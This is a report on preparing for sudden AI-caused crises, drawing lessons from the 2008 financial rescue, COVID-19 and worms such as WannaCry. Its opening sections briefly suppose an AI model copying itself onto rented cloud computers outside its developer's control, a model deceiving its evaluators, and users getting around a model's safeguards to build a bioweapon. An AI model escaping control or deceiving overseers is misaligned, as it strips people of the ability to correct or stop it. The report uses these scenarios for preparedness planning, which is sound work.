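# Lessons from pandemic, financial and cyber crisis responses for AI shocks

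## What a crisis response does, and what an AI shock would be

A crisis response is what a government does, with the firms, hospitals and agencies it depends on, to limit harm when a sudden event overwhelms ordinary arrangements. Preparedness is what they put in place beforehand, such as plans, legal powers, trained people and stockpiles, so that the response can start at once. Governments have long practice at both for floods, epidemics and bank failures, but almost none for sudden harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the thinking about how to prepare for AI shocks borrows from other kinds of crisis.

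The financial crisis of 2008, the COVID-19 pandemic and a series of cyber incidents left unusually full records. The financial crisis began with losses on American mortgages and turned into a worldwide run on banks and other lenders. That September it brought down the investment bank Lehman Brothers, in the largest bankruptcy in United States history. COVID-19, a disease caused by a new coronavirus, spread around the world from early 2020. It had killed some 211,000 people in Britain by the time of a House of Lords (2023) debate on extreme risks, whose opening speaker recalled earlier advice that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. In 2017 two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread as malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening a file. WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company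 CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world within hours.

### Six jobs

These events look very different, but in each of them somebody had to do the same six jobs.

- Noticing the event. Someone must see that something is wrong and get word to people who can act. With AI the first witnesses may be a developer's own staff. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagine employees who fear what a new system could do but have no idea which official to call. They recommend that the US government interview such employees regularly, run a hotline with specialist staff, and place resident inspectors inside companies, as it does in nuclear power.
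- Deciding. Officials must choose a course while the facts are still unclear. A trigger makes this quicker: it is a condition that they agree on in advance and that starts a defined action as soon as it occurs.
- Holding the legal power to act. An emergency authority is a legal power that lets officials act in a crisis without the usual approvals. Without one, an official who has noticed the problem and decided correctly can still only ask.
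- Surging people and supplies. Surge capacity is the ability to expand staff, supplies or production quickly, far beyond normal levels.
- Coordinating across borders. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to two devices that older regimes have for this. The International Health Regulations oblige states to pass on warning signs of disease within fixed times, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so that governments need not argue about words in the middle of one.
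- Learning afterwards. Inquiries and new laws do some of this work. Exercises do some of it ahead of time: they are rehearsals, from a discussion around a table to a full simulation, that expose gaps in a plan before a real event does.

These jobs already raise concrete questions for AI. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if an unreleased model copied itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud computers. Who would detect it? Which agency would be responsible, whom should it consult, and what law would let anyone order the computers shut down? A government can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is, and if it cannot answer them, it has found a gap in its preparedness.

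### What counts as an AI shock

An AI shock is a sudden or fast-growing harm, caused or enabled by AI systems, that is large enough to need a national response. This definition excludes most everyday problems with AI, such as a chatbot's bad advice or a biased hiring tool, even when they seriously harm the people affected.

An AI-enabled cyberattack on public services is the easiest AI shock to picture, because Britain already plans for something close to it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the 2026 edition of the register, the official public list of national risks, adds a scenario in which attackers put destructive malware into a water company's control systems. The company can no longer monitor or control its own network, recovery takes months, and the impact rating allows for up to 200 deaths. The scenario doesn't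 require AI, but the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes AI as automating such attacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people launch them.

Another example is AI help with a biological attack. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which users get around the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop a weapon. Once people fall ill, most of the response would be an ordinary epidemic response, but the model that helped the attackers may still be running while doctors treat the first patients. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published its parameters so that anyone can run it, nobody can recall it.

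A widely used model could suddenly fail or be withdrawn without an attack. If hospitals, call centres and government offices all rely on one system, a technical fault, a court order or a company's own decision could stop their work at the same time. The nearest official entry is "digital resilience failure", a risk the UK government added in 2026 after the 2024 outage.

The example with the least precedent is an AI system acting outside its operators' control, as with the self-copying model. Wasil and colleagues describe a developer that, under pressure from competitors, hands much of its research to its own AI system. The system improves faster than the staff can understand it, and its evaluators admit they could not tell if it were planning to deceive them. This was a thought experiment in 2024, but the AI incidents of 2026, though much smaller, have made it less remote.

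Slow change calls for taxes, training and ordinary legislation rather than a crisis response. If AI displaces clerks or translators over ten years, the harm may end up larger than that of many emergencies, but it would not begin on any particular day, so no trigger would activate and there would be no obvious moment to use emergency powers. The British government's guide similarly distinguishes acute risks, which are discrete events that need a sudden emergency response, from chronic risks, which wear away the economy, security or way of life over many years. Slow changes can still be severe. *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 House of Lords committee report, counts some of them, such as antimicrobial resistance, among extreme risks. Slow change can also create the conditions for a shock, since years of gradual reliance on one model would make its sudden withdrawal a crisis.

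### Why planners reason by analogy

Governments usually decide what to prepare for by estimating how likely each danger is and how much damage it would do. Mengesha and colleagues build their argument on Britain's version of this method.

Government departments contribute risks to a classified National Security Risk Assessment, and the National Risk Register is its public version. The July 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes, and score it from one to five for likelihood and for impact, which places the risk on a grid. Under an older official guide, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), risks in the red part of the grid were likely to need their own plans, and planners could deal with the consequences of others more generically.

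Under that guide, a risk could reach the grid only if there was a credible possibility that the event would occur within two years. This generally meant a chance of at least one in 100,000 in the next year, or credible evidence that attackers had the intent and the capability and that Britain was vulnerable. (The guide also gives the figure as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times smaller than one in 100,000; presumably its drafters meant the fraction.) Officials could also set a risk aside for later review if there was too little evidence to assess it.

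Mengesha and colleagues argue that the short time horizon, the minimum likelihood threshold and the classification of AI as a chronic risk together exclude the novel, hard-to-anticipate events that advanced AI may cause. Some parts of this argument are stronger than others.

The two-year horizon they cite is out of date for some risks. The 2023 register extended it to five years for non-malicious risks, a change that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed. The 2026 guide keeps five years for those and two for malicious risks, on the grounds that malicious threats change more quickly. An AI-enabled cyberattack would fall under the two-year horizon, while a system that escaped control with no attacker behind it would presumably fall under the five-year one, even though AI changes a lot in that time.

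The minimum likelihood is not very high either. Mengesha and colleagues themselves note that some forecasts now put extreme AI risks well above one in 100,000, which would be enough for AI to pass. It is harder to produce an estimate that officials will endorse. A department assessing floods has river records and numerical models. AI has no comparable series of past events, experts' forecasts of when given capabilities will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, and some abilities have appeared abruptly. Such a risk tends to drop out of the process for lack of evidence rather than for low likelihood. This weakness predates the current concern about AI. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to the Lords committee, Hilton judged that Britain was likely to be poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is difficult to estimate.

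I think the classification of AI matters most for what departments then do. The 2026 guide names "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as a chronic risk, beside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Officials assess chronic risks by a separate method, in the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 of them. The government can reasonably reply that it requires departments to show how chronic risks, including AI, feed into acute events, and that it prepares for consequences that many emergencies share. A hospital without power needs generators whether a storm or an AI-assisted intruder cut the supply. This approach works well for cyberattacks and fairly well for epidemics. It works much less well for a model running outside human control on rented computers, because no entry for floods, outages or disease gives anyone the job of finding the model or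 the power to shut it down.

Even a good ranking of risks would not ensure that a country is prepared for them. The Lords committee observed that pandemics had ranked among Britain's most significant risks for over a decade, yet the country was still unprepared for COVID-19, with a plan for influenza that did not fit the new disease.

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting instead from what a government must be able to do. They collect scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI with biology, and AI with cyber. They look for a scenario for each combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether the AI acts without human approval, rather than picking the most likely scenarios. This guards against lopsided lists, such as the 15 scenarios that once guided US national planning, 12 of which concerned terrorism. For each scenario,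 they then ask whether each government capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities and judged that all but one would need preparation in advance. Existing institutions seemed able to handle part of a biological or cyber emergency but much less of a loss of control, where some scenarios depended on 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. The team made the ratings itself, with at most two for each capability, and presents them as an illustration of the method. The UK government (2025) has taken a small step in the same direction, reporting that it had started work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot that considers response capabilities across a broader range of scenarios.

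Planning by capability does not require a probability, but it does require evidence about which measures work. Mengesha and colleagues concede that where a state has never acted, a rating of a measure's effectiveness is an informed guess. Planners keep going back to past crises because these are the nearest thing to data on which measures work.

### When a lesson transfers

A lesson from a failed crisis response applies to an AI shock only if the cause of the failure is also present in the AI case. A computer worm resembles an AI system that copies itself, and a bank run resembles a rush to leave a failing AI provider, but these similarities are weak evidence that the same measures would help.

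Applying the test takes care, since a failure often has several causes and the people responsible may dispute them. It also requires checking what has changed. Mengesha gives three reasons why coordination is harder for AI than for nuclear accidents, epidemics or attacks on infrastructure. First, AI harms lack clear boundaries, so one event may be partly a cyber incident and partly a biological one. Second, the older regimes learned by doing, which is dangerous with AI because the harms are more severe and leave less time to respond. Third, those regimes had decades to build trust, whereas AI governance has to build its arrangements before the kind of event that usually prompts them.

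The test can give different results for the same lesson depending on the AI shock, as mask stockpiling shows. Suppose that hospitals ran short of masks in 2020 because every country wanted them in the same weeks. An AI-enabled biological attack could cause the same surge in demand, and a stockpile of masks would help. If a widely used model failed, masks would be irrelevant, but a shortage would arise from the same cause, because thousands of customers would turn to the same few rival providers at once and find too little computing capacity. If a model had copied itself onto rented machines, responders would be short of information about where it was running, which a stockpile can't supply.

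## Emergency powers improvised in the 2008 financial crisis

In September 2008, American officials could see the financial panic as it happened but often lacked the legal power to stop it. Their lawyers searched for that power in statutes Congress had written for the Depression of the 1930s, and sometimes found it.

### How a run works

Banks and investment firms buy long-term assets, such as mortgages and property, with loans that they renew every few days or weeks. Once some lenders doubt a firm, every lender has a reason to stop renewing before the others do, because those who wait may find no cash left. The firm then has to sell assets quickly at low prices, and the losses can ruin it even if it could have repaid everyone given more time.

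Before 2008, investment bankers did not expect lenders to cut off one kind of short-term loan, the repurchase agreement, or repo. The borrower in a repo hands over securities worth more than the cash it receives, so the lender can recover its money by selling them if the borrower fails. The economist Laurence Ball (2016) reports in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* that Lehman had more than $200 billion of repos in early 2008. Lenders still cut off the investment bank Bear Stearns in March and Lehman in September, and Ball finds the reasons not entirely clear.

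A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends to solvent institutions when nobody else will. It can stop a run because it creates the money it lends and can wait years for asset prices to recover. The firm pledges its assets instead of selling them, and uses the loan to repay lenders who want their money back. Once the other lenders see that the cash will not run out, they no longer need to rush to withdraw their money. But a loan cannot rescue a firm whose debts exceed its assets, because it only adds another debt. Firms may also avoid borrowing because asking the central bank for money looks like weakness. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, had this problem in 2007 and began auctioning loans to banks that December to remove the stigma.

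### The powers on the shelf

A government agency may do only what the law permits. Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt (2018), who were general counsels of the Fed's board, the New York Fed and the Treasury during the crisis, list the government's powers at its start in *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response*. The president could close every bank. The Treasury controlled a fund of about $50 billion for defending the dollar. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, could wind up a failing bank, but nobody could do the same for an investment bank or an insurer. No agency could put capital into any financial firm.

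The remaining option was section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress had added in 1932 to let the Fed lend to "any individual, partnership, or corporation" in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Five of the Fed's seven governors had to approve, the borrower had to be unable to get credit elsewhere, and the loan had to be "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional Reserve Bank that made it. Between 1932 and 1936 the Fed made 123 such loans, totaling $1.5 million, to borrowers including a vegetable farmer and a typewriter manufacturer. It then lent nothing to non-banks under the section for more than 70 years.

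Two small amendments prompted by earlier emergencies turned out to matter in 2008. After the stock market crash of 1987, Congress, with securities firms in mind, widened the collateral that the Fed could accept. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it allowed fewer than five governors to act by unanimous vote if the others were unavailable.

### From Bear Stearns to TARP

The Fed needed the second amendment almost at once. On Friday 14 March 2008, Bear Stearns needed a loan to get through the day. Two seats on the board were vacant and one governor was travelling and unreachable, so the remaining four voted 4–0 to lend under section 13(3). JPMorgan Chase then agreed to buy Bear, and the Fed lent about $29 billion to a new company, Maiden Lane, which bought Bear's troubled assets. JPMorgan added $1 billion to absorb the first losses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal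 Reserve* report on emergency lending (2020), this and similar deals were structured as loans but in substance moved assets from the firms' books to the Fed's.

Lehman had almost no cash left by Friday 12 September. Over the weekend officials nearly arranged its sale to the British bank Barclays, but Barclays could not guarantee Lehman's debts without a shareholder vote, which would have taken a month or two. The Fed declined to provide a guarantee in the meantime, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 on Monday morning. The Fed then used section 13(3) to lend between $20 billion and $28 billion to Lehman's New York brokerage for three days, until Barclays bought most of the brokerage.

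On Tuesday 16 September the Fed used the same section to offer an $85 billion credit line to American International Group (AIG), a huge insurer that also faced collapse. According to Alvarez and colleagues, AIG differed from Lehman because it could pledge its shares in large, healthy insurance companies. The Fed also took about 79% of AIG's stock as a condition of the loan. Some shareholders sued, arguing that a lender had no right to demand this, and lost.

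By then investors were withdrawing from money market funds, which many people had treated like bank accounts. The Treasury had no power over such funds, but on 19 September it guaranteed them anyway, which stopped the run. It used the Exchange Stabilization Fund, its reserve for defending the dollar. The legal reasoning was that a run would force the funds into fire sales, which would hurt the economy, spread abroad and push the dollar down.

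These measures could supply cash or a promise of it, but they could not replace money that banks had already lost on mortgages. The Treasury asked Congress for a new law to do that. The House voted the first bill down on 29 September. Congress passed a revised version on 3 October, creating the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), with up to $700 billion to spend.

The Troubled Asset Relief Program was named for its original plan, which was to buy bad mortgage assets. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson soon decided to buy shares in the banks instead. Much of the appeal was that buying shares adds directly to a bank's capital. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 and $5 of its own capital to absorb losses. If the Treasury buys $5 of the bank's assets at their current value, the bank has more cash but still only $5 of capital, whereas buying $5 of new shares doubles its capital. The switch needed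 no further vote, because the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act defined troubled assets to include any financial instrument whose purchase the secretary, after consulting the Fed's chairman, judged necessary for market stability. Some members of Congress objected to the policy, but Alvarez and colleagues maintain that its legality was never in doubt.

Meanwhile the Fed extended its use of section 13(3) from single firms to whole markets. It opened lending programmes for securities dealers, money funds and companies that borrow by selling short-term debt, and used other powers to lend dollars to foreign central banks. Credit under section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion in November 2008. The Congressional Research Service calculates that borrowers repaid all of it and that the Fed earned more than $30 billion, although some of the loans were riskier than ordinary lending to banks.

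### The dispute over Lehman

Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman in 2008, has said that he could have saved Lehman only by breaking the law. Paulson and Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, have given the same explanation, that Lehman lacked enough good collateral to secure the loan it needed.

Ball tested this against Lehman's accounts. At the end of August the firm reported assets of about $600 billion and liabilities of $572 billion. Other financial institutions thought it had overvalued its property and private investments by $15 billion to $30 billion, which would put its equity between minus $2 billion and $13 billion. But $115 billion of its debt was not due for at least a year. Ball reasons that even if every other creditor had demanded repayment at once and Lehman could have sold nothing, it would have needed to borrow $455 billion and could have pledged assets worth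 about $570 billion. On those figures the Fed could have marked the collateral down by a fifth and still covered its loan, because Lehman's long-term creditors would have taken the first losses.

His 2016 estimate of the likelier need is much smaller, at $88 billion, against at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Fed programme for securities dealers accepted. Ball (2018), in *Lehman's Collateral and the Feasibility of Liquidity Support*, puts the figures at $84 billion and $114 billion, which leaves a smaller margin.

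Officials' conduct also counts against the explanation that Lehman had too little collateral for the Fed to lend to it legally. Ball found no discussion of section 13(3)'s legal limits in the surviving records from before the bankruptcy. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that officials had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare. He did not mention collateral until 7 October, and later said he regretted not being more straightforward at first. When a congressional inquiry asked for the size of the collateral shortfall in dollars, he gave no figure. The Fed also refused to let Lehman's London brokerage borrow from the dealers' programme, then allowed the London arms of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch to do so from 21 September.

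The officials' best argument is that no fixed amount of collateral could secure the help Lehman needed. Alvarez and colleagues say that keeping the firm alive until Barclays's shareholders voted required an open-ended guarantee. They add that the firms that examined Lehman's books that weekend saw large hidden losses. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* doubts that Lehman was solvent, that the Fed had authority to lend to an insolvent firm, and that a loan would have limited the crisis.

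Insolvency was less of a legal obstacle than it seems, because in 2008 section 13(3) did not require borrowers to be solvent. It required the Reserve Bank to be satisfied with its security, which left a great deal to judgment. A scholar quoted in Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* calls the idea of a statutory barrier "pure spin", since courts had no obvious way to review the Fed's decision. The Fed was also less demanding in October, when it bought companies' unsecured short-term debt on the theory that a pool of fees from the borrowers worked like a guarantor's signature.

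The evidence therefore supports Ball's main point that the law probably allowed a secured loan and that lack of power was probably not why the Fed didn't make one. He attributes the decision chiefly to Paulson, who had no legal authority over Fed loans, had been stung by criticism of earlier rescues and said "I can't be Mr. Bailout". It is much less certain that a loan would have saved Lehman. Ball calls his estimate of the firm's needs speculative and accepts that it might have failed later, though in a more orderly way.

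### The 2009 stress test

By early 2009 the government had lent to banks, guaranteed their debts and bought their shares, but investors still distrusted all of them. Investors expected heavy losses but could not tell which banks would suffer them or how large they would be. In February the Treasury announced that supervisors would simultaneously examine the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets.

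Bernanke described the method in a speech that May. Each firm estimated its losses and earnings for two years under two scenarios, the consensus forecast and a deeper recession. More than 150 examiners and analysts spent ten weeks challenging these estimates, comparing them across firms and checking them against their own models. They then calculated how much capital each firm would need to still be sound and able to lend at the end of 2010 if the deeper recession came.

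The regulators published the results firm by firm on 7 May. According to Bernanke (2009), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, the 19 firms could lose a further $600 billion in the bad scenario. Ten of them needed $185 billion more capital, but they had already raised or otherwise found $110 billion and had six months to raise the remaining $75 billion.

Publishing bad news about banks can start a run, but two features of the exercise made a run less likely. First, its loss assumptions were credible. The assumed two-year loss rate on loans, 9.1%, was higher than in any two years since 1920 and close to estimates by the International Monetary Fund and a rating agency. Second, the Treasury had committed to supply the capital if private investors would not, so a poor result meant that a bank had to raise money, not that it would fail. The Dallas Fed (2009) noted that by November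 the ten firms had increased their common equity, the shareholders' money that takes losses first, by more than $77 billion.

*The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) examined bank share prices around the stress test announcements and found that the test gave investors new information. Investors had largely worked out which banks were short of capital, but not by how much, and banks whose gaps were larger than expected lost value. Share prices cannot separate the test's effect on the panic from that of the Treasury's commitment. In a 2011 post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, Morgan said only that the test "may have helped quell the panic".

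### What officials could not see

The stress test worked partly because supervisors could demand a bank's loan records. They had known much less about firms that were not banks. AIG had a $79 billion exposure to mortgage securities through derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The majority on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, found that AIG's senior managers did not understand the terms and risks of those contracts, as ThinkAdvisor (2011) reported. The commission concluded that opaque balance sheets and complex connections between firms had made the panic worse.

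The government already had some of the missing information. Anton Valukas, the examiner whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate Lehman, told a House committee that regulators "failed to ask the right questions". According to Courthouse News, he added that better communication between the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises investment firms, and the Fed would have raised concerns before that last weekend.

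Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required firms to report derivative trades to central databases, set up a council of regulators to monitor risks across the financial system, and gave the council a research arm, the Office of Financial Research. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* explains that Congress created the office because officials discovered during the crisis how little data they had on firms outside traditional banking.

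Republicans in Congress tried to all but abolish that office in 2025, arguing that it duplicated the council's work, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled the provision out of the bill, according to Government Executive (2026). The administration has still cut the office's staff, and the Treasury Department's 2026 budget set a target of 70 employees. The office lost half its staff in 2025, and in 2026 the remaining employees heard that it would lose a further 30%, according to CFO Brew's *Treasury plans staff cuts at office that analyzes financial system risks* (2026).

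### How Congress narrowed the powers

Dodd-Frank also took away many of the powers officials had improvised. Under section 13(3) the Fed may now lend only through programmes with broad eligibility, which its 2015 rule defines as at least five eligible borrowers. It may not rescue a failing company or take assets off a single firm's books. The Treasury secretary must approve each programme, and the Fed must report to Congress within seven days and publish the borrowers' names a year after a programme closes. Congress had already barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money funds again, and the FDIC now needs Congress's consent to repeat its guarantee of bank debt. TARP's authority expired in October 2010.

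In exchange, Dodd-Frank created the Orderly Liquidation Authority, which lets the government close a large failing financial firm in a controlled way and charge the cost to the industry rather than to taxpayers. Bernanke has said that with this power in place, the Fed no longer needed to lend to individual firms like Bear and AIG.

The pandemic brought the first large test of the narrower section 13(3). In March 2020 the Fed opened six programmes within weeks. Four revived or closely copied programmes it had invented in 2008, so it began with working designs. One lent to banks so they could buy assets from money market funds. This eased the kind of pressure that the Treasury had relieved in 2008 with a guarantee that was now forbidden. Congress then added at least $454 billion to back the Fed's lending.

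The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found late in 2020 that borrowers had used only 1.2% of the lending programmes' $1.95 trillion capacity, and that the terms had deterred some borrowers (Reg Report, 2020). Yet the GAO later judged that the programmes appeared to have improved access to credit for companies and local governments. Both findings can be true, since a lender of last resort helps partly by being available, but the programmes probably failed borrowers who needed a loan and could not accept the terms.

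In March 2023 the Fed had to move faster. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and the bank failed on a Friday. By Monday morning the Fed had a new programme under section 13(3) that lent to banks against government-backed bonds at face value, although rising interest rates had pushed their market value well below that. The Treasury put up $25 billion against losses. The FDIC also used a systemic risk exception that predated 2008 to protect all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at a second bank that failed that weekend.

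Arseneau, Klee and colleagues (2025), in *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 2023 Banking Turmoil*, credit the two measures with helping to avert a wider crisis, but say it is nearly impossible to separate their effects. Their favourable verdict is unsurprising, since they are Fed staff. They also describe a flaw in the programme's design. In late 2023 its interest rate fell below what the Fed paid banks on their reserves, and some banks appear to have borrowed just to profit from the difference, until the Fed changed the terms in January 2024. Borrowers had repaid everything by March 2025.

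Neither episode tested how regulators would manage without the powers that Congress had removed. The Fed was helping whole markets in 2020, and the firms that failed in 2023 were banks, which the FDIC already knew how to close. No large non-bank has collapsed as AIG did, and nobody has used the liquidation procedure.

### The accountability objection

Critics object to how officials used their powers in 2008, even where the results were good. A handful of officials, most of them unelected, committed hundreds of billions of dollars on novel readings of old laws, and courts had little chance to intervene. The choices also looked arbitrary. The inquiry commission's majority held that rescuing Bear, letting Lehman fail and then saving AIG added to the panic because investors could not guess who would be next. Firms that expect a rescue may also take bigger risks. Jeb Hensarling, a former chairman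 of the House Financial Services Committee, contends that even Dodd-Frank failed to rein in the Fed. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* briefing for the Congress of 2025–26 likewise says that few practical limits on the Fed remain beyond the bar on bailing out failing firms.

Alvarez and colleagues reply that weak powers do not prevent a crisis and only make it more costly. They would give officials a wide set of tools, with strict rules on who must approve their use, when and for how long. As former Fed and Treasury officials, they can be expected to favour broad powers for those institutions, but events in 2023 offer some support for their view. The Treasury secretary approved the lending programme, and the Fed sent Congress updates on it up to the *Periodic Report* (2025). These controls did not stop the programme from opening within a weekend.

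The harder problem with leaving such decisions to Congress is speed. If another AIG failed and the liquidation procedure did not work, officials would have to ask for a new law. In 2008, passing one took two weeks and a second vote while the panic spread.

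## Private responders and luck in stopping WannaCry and earlier worms

Only a central bank can create the money that stops a bank run, but the technical skill and network control needed to stop a computer worm belong mostly to companies, universities and independent researchers. Governments therefore played a small part in containing the first famous worms. Containing WannaCry in 2017 also depended on a quirk in the worm itself.

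### How a worm spreads

A worm exploits a flaw in a program that accepts messages from other computers by sending it a message that makes it run the worm's code. The newly infected machine then looks for other vulnerable machines and infects them the same way. If every infected machine infected one more each hour, a single infection would become more than 16 million in a day, though real worms slow down as vulnerable machines run out.

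A patch, a software update that closes a known flaw, keeps the worm out. But publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw is, so the people who maintain computers must install it before attackers exploit the flaw. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), an audit of the response to the first big internet worm, explains why they are often too late. Many managed their systems part-time, alongside their research. Some feared that an update would introduce new errors, and others had no maintenance contract and would have had to pay for the update. Some institutions did not know who their system managers were. One supplier had to prepare about 12 versions of each patch and said that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars.

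### The Morris worm, 1988

Robert Morris, a graduate student, released that first worm on 2 November 1988, when the internet linked about 60,000 computers, most of them used for research. The worm exploited flaws in two common programs, guessed passwords, and used settings that let trusted computers log in to each other without a password. The first reports came at 9 p.m., and by early morning the worm had infected thousands of machines. The usual figure of 6,000 is extrapolated from an estimate that the worm had reached 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users put the total between 1,000 and 3,000.

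University experts did most of the work to stop the worm. A group at Berkeley had published patches for both flaws by late the next night, and most sites were clean by Friday evening. But nobody had a plan for such an emergency, and people who found the worm did not know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected from the internet, which protected them but cut them off from news of the fixes. The worm destroyed no files, though experts told GAO that a few changes to its code would have let it do so.

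Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), the first organisation of its kind. It had five staff at Carnegie Mellon University and more than 100 specialists on call. It could recommend measures but not order them, and its officials knew they had to earn the trust of the people they advised.

### Conficker, 2008

Twenty years later, volunteers had to organise the response to a much larger worm. Microsoft published a patch for a serious Windows flaw on 23 October 2008, and Conficker began exploiting the flaw about four weeks later. One security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker* (Shin, Gu and colleagues, 2011) cites earlier estimates of 7 million to 15 million infected machines.

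Conficker turned infected computers into a botnet, a network of machines that the worm's author could command remotely. Every day each machine used a formula to generate 250 domain names and tried to contact them. The author needed to register only one of those names to send the machines new instructions. Researchers worked out the formula, calculated the names in advance and registered them first. They pointed the names at their own servers, known as sinkholes, which also counted the infected machines that connected.

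From early 2009, the Conficker Working Group coordinated the effort to block the domain names that the Conficker worm generated. It brought together Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the registries that run domains such as .com. ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, waived its fees. Conficker's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day across 116 top-level domains, most of them national. The group had less than three weeks to win over registries in more than 100 countries, and on the first day it blocked every name.

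For *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, the Rendon Group interviewed 15 of the working group's members. Nearly all thought they had kept the worm's author from using the botnet for a major attack. But they were judging their own work, and nobody ever identified the author or learned what the botnet was for. In March 2009 the volunteers failed to block a few domains because of human error, and despite their efforts nearly a million machines upgraded to the new version of the worm. In April the author sent those machines more code through direct links between them, which blocking domains could not stop. The code installed other malware and fake security software for a month. The damage stayed small at least partly because the author did no more.

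Members were much less satisfied with the clean-up. At least five million computers were still infected in 2010, and one member called the clean-up an "absolute failure". Many volunteers had full-time jobs and burned out. One described the US government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although federal money had paid for some of the most useful analysis of the code.

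### WannaCry, 12 May 2017

WannaCry exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The US National Security Agency had developed a tool to attack the flaw. Microsoft published a patch in March 2017, and in April a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the tool. Attackers later identified as a group linked to North Korea combined it with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

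Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who blogged as MalwareTech, described the day of the WannaCry outbreak in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). He was on holiday, and at about 2:30 p.m. he found many reports of infected hospitals on a British government platform for sharing threat information. A fellow researcher helped him get a copy of the malware. When he ran it on an isolated machine, he saw it try to contact a domain name that nobody owned, and he registered the name.

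Hutchins registered domain names found in malware as part of his job, and had registered several thousand in the previous year to track botnets. At first he thought that registering WannaCry's domain had only given him a way to count victims. Early that evening an employee who had read the code told him that the registration had triggered the encryption. Another researcher, Darien Huss, then posted that it had stopped the malware. To test this, Hutchins ran the malware again, and nothing happened. When he blocked his machine's access to the domain and reran the malware, it encrypted his files.

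The kill switch was a single check at the start of the program. WannaCry tried to connect to the domain, shut down if it succeeded, and otherwise went on to encrypt files and spread. Hutchins believes the check was a clumsy defence against researchers. Some of the isolated systems they use to study malware answer requests for any domain, even one that does not exist, so a reply from an unregistered domain would indicate that someone was studying the malware. Once Hutchins had registered the name, every new copy that could reach the domain shut down.

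Registering the domain did not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and it protected other machines only while the domain stayed reachable. Hutchins's servers were close to their maximum load that afternoon because of traffic from a large botnet he had captured the week before.

The domain also did not protect anyone from a modified version. The attackers needed only to delete the check and release WannaCry again to make unpatched machines as vulnerable as before. On 15 May Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new sample that used a different domain, which the company registered in time. NotPetya, which reused the same exploit the following month, had no such check.

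### What auditors found in the NHS

WannaCry badly disrupted England's National Health Service (NHS), although the attackers had not specifically targeted it. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the attack affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals, ambulances and other services, or 34%. It locked 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 avoided infection but still faced disruption. Some had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative because central advice came too late, and some could not reach records shared with an infected trust.

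Five trusts had to divert emergency patients to other hospitals. NHS England, which runs the service nationally, counted 6,912 cancelled appointments. It estimated the total at 19,494, based on the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments, but did not try to establish the exact number. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for suspected cancer had appointments cancelled. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients.

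Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch already existed. NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had told trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to install it, but nobody had a formal way of checking whether they did. Before the attack, the agency had inspected the cyber security of 88 trusts. All 88 failed, and it had no power to make them improve. Some machines were hard to patch. About 5% of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, and in some cases XP was built into scanners that only the supplier could update. Even so, trusts could have kept WannaCry out by managing the firewalls between their networks and the internet.

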